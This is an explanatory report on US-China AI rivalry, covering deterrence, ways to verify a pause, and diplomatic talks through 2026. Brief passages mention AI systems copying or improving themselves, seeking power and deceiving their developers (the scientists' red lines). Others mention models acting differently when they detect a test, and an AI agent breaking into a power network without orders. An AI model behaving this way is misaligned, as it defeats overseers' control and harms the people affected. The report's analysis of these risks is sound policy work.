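Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took a middle position in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI because China would notice it and respond. They expected the threat of sabotage by rivals to deter states from trying to seize AI dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other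 could destroy it in return.

A state that believed its rival was close to a decisive advantage could first spy on it and secretly use cyberattacks to spoil the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would gain little by trying to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to continue competing, for example by building chip factories at home.

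Critics have several reasons to doubt that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence:

- A nuclear attack is obvious, but a dangerous training run can look like ordinary commercial work. A state might act too late, or attack a harmless project.
- Sabotage may only cause a delay. A developer can keep copies of its models and continue in another data centre, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly.
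- Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. Here a state would have to strike first, perhaps against data centres in a nuclear-armed country, and the victim might retaliate.

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its strength, which makes war more likely.

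Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are probably right that a state would be tempted to sabotage a rival on the verge of dominance, since even Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, expects this. But the threat of sabotage may not prevent a race, because governments would first have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance and be able to recognise one. *Against racing to AGI* therefore treats carefully designed deterrence as a possible addition to cooperation.

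### China's reasons for competing

China's most established argument for competing is technological independence. In 2016 Xi called dependence on others for core technology the greatest hidden danger to China's internet sector. Two years later, the American government banned companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal exports. ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks. For Chinese officials, the case showed that another government could shut down a large Chinese company. The later chip controls applied similar pressure to a whole industry.

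An economy that depends on AI would be even more exposed if its chips or models came from a rival. So it can make sense for China to pay more for worse domestic chips, much as a country might pay more for domestic food or energy. But Chinese developers then get less computing power for their money, which could keep them behind for longer.

Chinese responses to Amodei's September essay add a political argument. According to Stan, the Chinese commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on slowing AI while trying to hold China back. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which People's Daily reprinted from the state newspaper Global Times, accused him of trying to protect his business. State media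 have their own reasons for making these accusations, but Xiang identified a real tension, since Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls for both coordination with China and strict export controls.

The essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* explains why competing to stay ahead could backfire. It criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which then responds in kind. If Chinese leaders accepted Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence, they would have to conclude that an American lead threatened their nuclear deterrent and perhaps their survival, which would give them a reason to race too.

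### Winning a race or staying competitive

*Against racing to AGI* says that a race, unlike ordinary competition, has an end point. Countries compete to have larger economies, but no country wins by reaching a final size. A race to AGI ends only if the winner can then dominate everyone else. If it can't, the losers can catch up, so coming second is much less frightening.

| Argument | What it requires |
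|---|---|
| Preventing authoritarian dominance | Winning, if the winner could dominate. Otherwise, having comparable AI |
| Gaining time for safety | A lead of many months, and a willingness to use it up |
| Negotiating from strength | Near-certain victory in Aschenbrenner's version, but only leverage in Salib's |
| Guarding against cheating | The ability to detect it and catch up in time |
| Earlier cures and growth | Fast progress by anyone |
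| Kreps's case for stability | AGI arriving sooner, whoever builds it |
| Deterrence by sabotage | The ability to detect and stop a bid for dominance |
| Technological independence | Adequate chips and models from home |

Most of these arguments do not require a country to build AGI before its rivals. Bauschard, for example, thinks the United States can't stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough technological, economic and military strength to defend themselves, but he opposes pursuing an overwhelming lead. A country that wants only to stay competitive could accept limits on the most dangerous research if its rival did too, but one that believes the winner will dominate has much less reason to accept limits, unless it fears losing control of AI more than losing the race.

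## Could each country check that the other was keeping an agreement?

Each country could only partly check that the other was keeping an agreement. In 2026 the United States and China could probably find most of each other's large data centres, but neither could confirm what the chips inside were doing without seeing the other's secrets, and both would probably miss a small hidden project. They could therefore check an agreement about chip factories or large data centres much more easily than one about research.

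Some forms of cooperation need hardly any checking. A country that warns its rival about a runaway AI system loses little if the rival never does the same, and anyone who receives a safety method can test it. Common standards need more checking, because a developer could claim to have run a test that it skipped. Mutual limits depend almost entirely on checking, since each country would hold back only if it was confident that the other was doing so too.

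Negotiators may also have to set limits on what they can measure rather than on what worries them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on limiting the computing power used in training, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on whether a model is safe.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals keep arming when an agreement to stop would leave both better off. A country can prove that it is complying by letting in enough inspectors, so the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, does not fully explain why they keep arming. In their model, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspection had no side effects.

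Verification is difficult because inspectors also see more than they came to check. They must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two countries can't reach an agreement.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons and also organised his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States went to war in 2003.

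Countries can check compliance without exposing military secrets when they can watch from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to limit military aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making them. Satellites later allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to limit missiles in fixed silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could miss, so it needed inspectors. American negotiators reduced the risk of exposing secrets with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

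The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is common. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and three settings can't show how often the problem was the main reason talks failed.

### What a data centre would give away

A large data centre is hard to hide because it is big and slow to build, but its use is harder to check because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a more powerful model. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

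A data centre also holds valuable secrets, including customers' data, training methods and the model's weights (its learned parameters). An inspector who copied the weights would leave with the model itself, whereas a visitor to a missile factory could at most take away the design. Inspectors might also learn how to sabotage the site.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a country is complying. But each government would have to believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated the inspectorate, and the history of the Iraq inspections gives them reason to doubt that.

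A broader ban would be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman note that if the interwar powers had banned all motor vehicles, nobody would have needed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Such a ban would have done enormous damage to the economy. Similarly, inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre is switched off, but the country would lose everything useful that the data centre did.

### Methods available in 2026

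*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The table follows those ratings for every method except whistleblowing, which the paper does not rate.

| What to check | Method | State in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Watch the factories and register every chip | Watching is possible now; a registry is close | Each country must open its own factories |
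| Chip location | Time the signals between a chip and known servers | Close to wide use | Works only when chips are running |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and power use | Usable now | Misses small or well-hidden sites |
| Training runs | Repeat parts of a recorded run | Needs more research | Could expose secrets |
| Declared sites | On-site inspection | Usable now | Slow and intrusive |
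| Secret projects | Protect and reward whistleblowers | In use in other fields | Riskier for people in closed societies |

**Chip production** is the easiest place to start because so few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, and three companies make the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. But China is building up its own chip industry, so it would have to admit inspectors too.

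Older chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced, which is still enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

Chip location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server's signal within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost of the server network at 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year, which is tiny compared with chipmakers' profits. US congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that it could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In December, Nvidia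 announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to verify where chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

Avellar and Grunewald see such export checks as a test of the tools a treaty would need. But Nvidia's system supports audits by the US Commerce Department, which aims to keep chips away from China. Neither government would have much reason to trust the other country's system.

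Large data centres stand out because of their cooling equipment and constant demand for power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In the test they rely on, software for analysing satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research, but a government deliberately hiding a site would make their job harder. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only about 2,000 chips, so satellites might have missed a data centre built only for that purpose.

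**Training records** could show what a developer had done with its chips. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector then chooses two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them with the same data and checks that the result matches the later copy. To protect the model, the two sides could do this on a computer cluster that both trust. Ansari judges that these methods and chips that count their own calculations still need research. Such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so if work began now they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

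Other researchers are trying to avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines how inspectors could record a "fingerprint" of all the data passing between a cluster and the outside world. Like the missile sensor of 1987, this would check what crosses a boundary.

**On-site inspection** needs no new technology. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI inspectors could work the same way. They would have to test the equipment as well as count it, because some of it could be fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with smuggling servers to China and using dummy machines to fool inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking the design of new data centres, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear plants, to make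 sure they have no hidden rooms.

**Whistleblowers** may be the best chance of discovering a secret project. The world learned of most of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. But a Chinese engineer who reported a state project would probably risk much more than an American one, so whistleblowing would probably expose more American cheating than Chinese. It will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know about each project.

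Ansari concludes that the verification methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites, because inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is doing could have it shut down. Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different kinds of agreement. Existing methods could support a complete halt at known sites, but an agreement that allowed some kinds of training and banned others would need better tools.

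### A pause with a time limit

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two powers and finds that the time left to respond to cheating shrinks as computing power grows.

In the main example, one country is six months ahead. The other advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less to pick up as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

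In a mutual pause, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. However, both keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. The later the trailing country starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up.

| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
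|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months needed to catch up | 12.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. Whether the follower would cheat depends on four payoffs, which are the same for both countries:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps pausing while the other cheats

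If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both countries get 1.0. If the probability of timely discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. That is less than the 2.5 from cooperating when *p* is above 32%, so monitoring can deter cheating without being close to perfect.

Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would pay more than 1.5 for it. At the price Gan assumes, that buys monitoring that takes 18 months on average to discover cheating. Such monitoring needs 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of success:

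critical window = 18 × ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. If the follower could catch up any faster, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than cooperation was worth. In the example, monitoring would cost too much after month 18.9 of the pause. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this result.

| Assumption | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation is supportable until |
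|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start, because the leader would need 13.79 months to respond and has only 12. Halving it keeps cooperation supportable until month 31.8. The agreement doesn't break down at that point, because the pause is due to end after 36 months and a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader restarted.

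Gan wrote the paper partly to test a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. The 18.9 months in the main example would cover less than a third of that period.

### How far to trust the result

The exact months mean little because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. The finding that the time to respond shrinks during a pause is more reliable, because it held in every version that left any time to respond.

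Several of the model's assumptions make an agreement look easier than it would be. A 32% chance of discovery may deter a government that only compares average payoffs, but cheating would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent the full 1.5, the chance of timely discovery at the start of the pause would be only 49%. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably want better odds. Another assumption is that every report of cheating is true and public, but real governments would argue about the evidence.

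A more important omission, which Gan acknowledges, is that the price of monitoring includes money and other resources but not the loss of secrets. If Coe and Vaynman are right, that loss is usually the main obstacle. Cheaper inspections would not help if a country kept inspectors out to protect its secrets.

The example also assumes a bigger lead than the United States seems to have. Asia Society estimated the gap at two to three months. If the follower relied only on its own research and had a quarter of the leader's computing power, it would have to be at least 4.9 months behind for an agreement to be supportable. A follower that depended on picking up the leader's methods would catch up more slowly as the gap closed, which would leave more time to respond.

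Other assumptions make an agreement look harder. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in the main example, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If being first to build that AI is what matters, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating.

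The model also assumes that computing power grows throughout the pause. If the countries froze it too, the follower would need at least 12 months to catch up whenever it started cheating, so the agreement would not have this time limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think the world could halt production of advanced chips because so few factories make them. A freeze would be expensive, since ordinary customers use the same chips, but it would address the cause of the problem and be easier to check than a ban on particular kinds of research.

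### What nuclear inspection can teach

AI chips, like nuclear material, come from a few specialised plants, and inspectors can keep accounts of both. Ansari argues that equipment for monitoring chips doesn't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on the same principle.

IAEA inspectors concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency then began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that chip inspectors who only confirm what a country has declared can likewise miss what it is hiding.

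The comparison fails in two important ways. First, a country can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it has, whereas it can't turn one warhead into a thousand overnight. Inspectors who watched a developer delete a dangerous model could not be sure that no copy survived. An agreement would therefore work better if it stopped developers from training a dangerous model than if it tried to remove the model afterwards.

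Second, developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of AI capability with less computing power, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little. To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power, and smaller projects are harder to find.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would take about eight years to reach the highest limit but only three days to reach the lowest. Satellites might therefore be enough to enforce a high limit but not a low one.

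Countries could slow this down by also restricting research into more efficient methods, but that would be the hardest part of an agreement to check. Scher cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half the innovations behind them took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them to confirm that many ideas work at full scale. To find the smaller experiments, governments would have to rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers.

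## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. These political commitments were not legally binding and did not limit AI development. Of the forms of cooperation described earlier, the two governments had agreed only to the least demanding, sharing warnings, and they had not publicly explained how that would work.

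### Bletchley and Geneva

On 1 November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, recognised that the most capable general models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together to understand the risks. The declaration contained no rules for developers and no penalties. The United States signed the main statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not, and China signed the one in Paris in February 2025 without the United States.

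The United States and China found it easier to agree at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about helping developing countries build up their AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California, and their governments announced a channel for consulting each other on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common goals the channel could become another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

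Officials used the channel once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese government's account on gov.cn, they discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it, and China argued that the United Nations should take the main role. China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and the United States raised China's misuse of AI. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement (China-US Focus, 2024), although both governments said they were satisfied with it.

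No second round followed while Biden was in office, perhaps partly because the two governments wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised discussion of security risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think the delegations also had the wrong mix of people, and they want each country to send senior officials together with technical experts.

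### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, for the last time during Biden's presidency. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also said countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the only limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing in nearly the same words. It required little of either government. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, and there was no sign that Chinese leaders wanted to give the decision to a machine. The statement also doesn't cover the steps before the decision. An AI system could detect an apparent attack and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might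 simply approve it. Neither country offered the other a way to check what software its nuclear forces use.

Broader promises about military AI have been harder to get. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on the responsible use of AI in war, but neither the United States nor China did.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also organised cooperation without the United States. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, the city where China wanted to base the organisation. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had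 formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing countries, at the Shanghai conference that month. These are probably the same countries, not counting China.

China presents the organisation as a way to share AI more widely instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. This could help poorer countries get models and training. But the organisation can't restrain the leading American developers, because the United States isn't a member. The organisation may also bring China diplomatic support against export controls. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a criticism of American chip controls.

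### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments returned to the subject of AI talks in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but he gave no date or agenda (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and found that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. The White House emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the relationship.

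The first talks took place in New York in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Officials discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, which must mean the first under Trump, since the Geneva talks came earlier. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

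At the end of the state visit, each government published its own list of results. The table compares the items on AI, using the American text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
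| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The countries agreed to establish one | The same |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China used "AI" throughout its text, so it evidently did not consider this binding. Otherwise the two versions are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording. Neither government promised to disclose anything specific or to change how its companies develop AI.

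The leaders' public remarks went further than these texts, in opposite directions. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, but neither government included this in its item on AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. His remarks were a poor guide to what his officials were negotiating, because his treasury secretary was meanwhile arranging a formal channel with China.

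The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. But the two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, and a Chinese analyst told the AP that such working-level arrangements could make stability more durable.

### A hotline without instructions

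The incident channel could keep a government from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. One Chinese scholar, whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina, warns of this risk. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power network, for example, Washington could call early to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in.

Some people compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement on that hotline specified the equipment, the cable route and a backup radio link, but Berkowitz noted that for the AI channel it was unclear which incidents would justify a warning or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the United States and China still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what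 would happen after an alert.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such arrangements can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Even the talks on safety at sea stopped for more than a year after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

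### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the leaders' next meeting. He said that the countries would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce the risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be more useful than a general exchange of views, because developers in both countries could apply what they learned.

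Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting of the year, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. This was a proposal rather than an agreement, and the account records no reply from Trump. China had already used almost the same words about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

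Trump's position was less clear. He and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These positions are compatible, because two countries can agree on guardrails without accepting global rules. However, nobody has described the guardrails, so they don't restrict either country.

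Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in a television interview that Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he described a narrower agreement that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

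If a general ordered an attack by a hundred drones that choose their own targets, it would violate the first version, because the drones would make military decisions without a person, but not the second, because a person launched the operation. The second version would allow most of the autonomous weapons that armies are now developing.

China's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI, so the evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

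### Whether the November dialogue took place

It is unclear whether the two governments held the dialogue they promised for November. On 17 November, EconoTimes described the talks as still due. The leaders talked about AI two days later, but neither China's account of their meeting nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or they may have counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue.

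American specialists had hoped for modest results. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on an October discussion at Brookings, where two goals for the November meeting were to make the talks regular and to find a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible. He suggested starting by sharing limited information, including about incidents already public, rather than negotiating detailed disclosure rules. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought experts could also compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

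James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not a suitable model yet. He argued that the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate limits. MacCarthy and Schonander also prefer an exchange of technical practices to an arms-control treaty. This approach requires little trust, but it leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

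### Chip limits three days before the meeting

The two governments competed throughout the talks. Around the time of the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that the new limits cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, though Bessent said they had ordered few.

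China did not cancel the meeting. That is good evidence that the two countries can discuss AI while competing over it, especially since China had broken off several other talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But the meetings also covered trade, farm exports and Iran, so both leaders had other reasons to attend.

Chip controls could still prevent a more ambitious agreement. Roytburg reported that looser controls were one of Xi's main aims in September, while MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep these controls out of the AI talks. Leaving them out makes small agreements easier to reach, but China is unlikely to accept limits on its most advanced AI without asking for something in return, most obviously access to chips. Bessent said that American developers needed to keep their lead.

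### Meetings between scientists

Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China, the United States and other countries. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The group met four times between October 2023 and July 2025, in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

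At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that a system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Others covered seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving the system's developers. In Venice six months later, they called on countries to create authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and to agree on what to do in an emergency. The incident channel of 2026 is a small step in that direction, although there is no public evidence that their proposal led to it.

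The agreement among these scientists is a limited guide to what governments would accept. The organisers invite people who already worry about AI, and signing a statement doesn't require them to give up any military or commercial advantage. A red line against self-improving AI would also now affect the plans of companies in both countries.

Other unofficial contacts involve people closer to companies and governments. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and have tried to agree on what basic terms mean. Diplomats call such meetings between people without official positions "Track II". They can continue when official talks stop, as happened after the official meeting in Geneva, and participants can test ideas without committing their governments. At a Tsinghua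 CISS discussion on restarting the official talks, the hosts suggested that keeping channels open might itself reduce risk. That is plausible, but Chan argues that official talks still matter because they show that China's top leaders approve.

### Joint research papers

American and Chinese researchers still write papers together, but their collaboration is growing more slowly. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2023, the number of AI papers with authors in both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but it grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate in the period.

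More recent figures from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, suggest that collaboration has held steady at a low level. The magazine WIRED found that 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) had authors from both countries in 2024, and 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) did in 2025. One conference can't represent the whole field, and companies now keep much of their most advanced work secret, so counts of published papers miss the work that matters most in the competition over frontier models.

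The two governments have a formal agreement on scientific cooperation, first signed in 1979. When they renewed it for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the American government said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. Researchers can still collaborate on AI outside the agreement, but their universities have to consider export controls and security rules, which may discourage collaboration even when it is legal.
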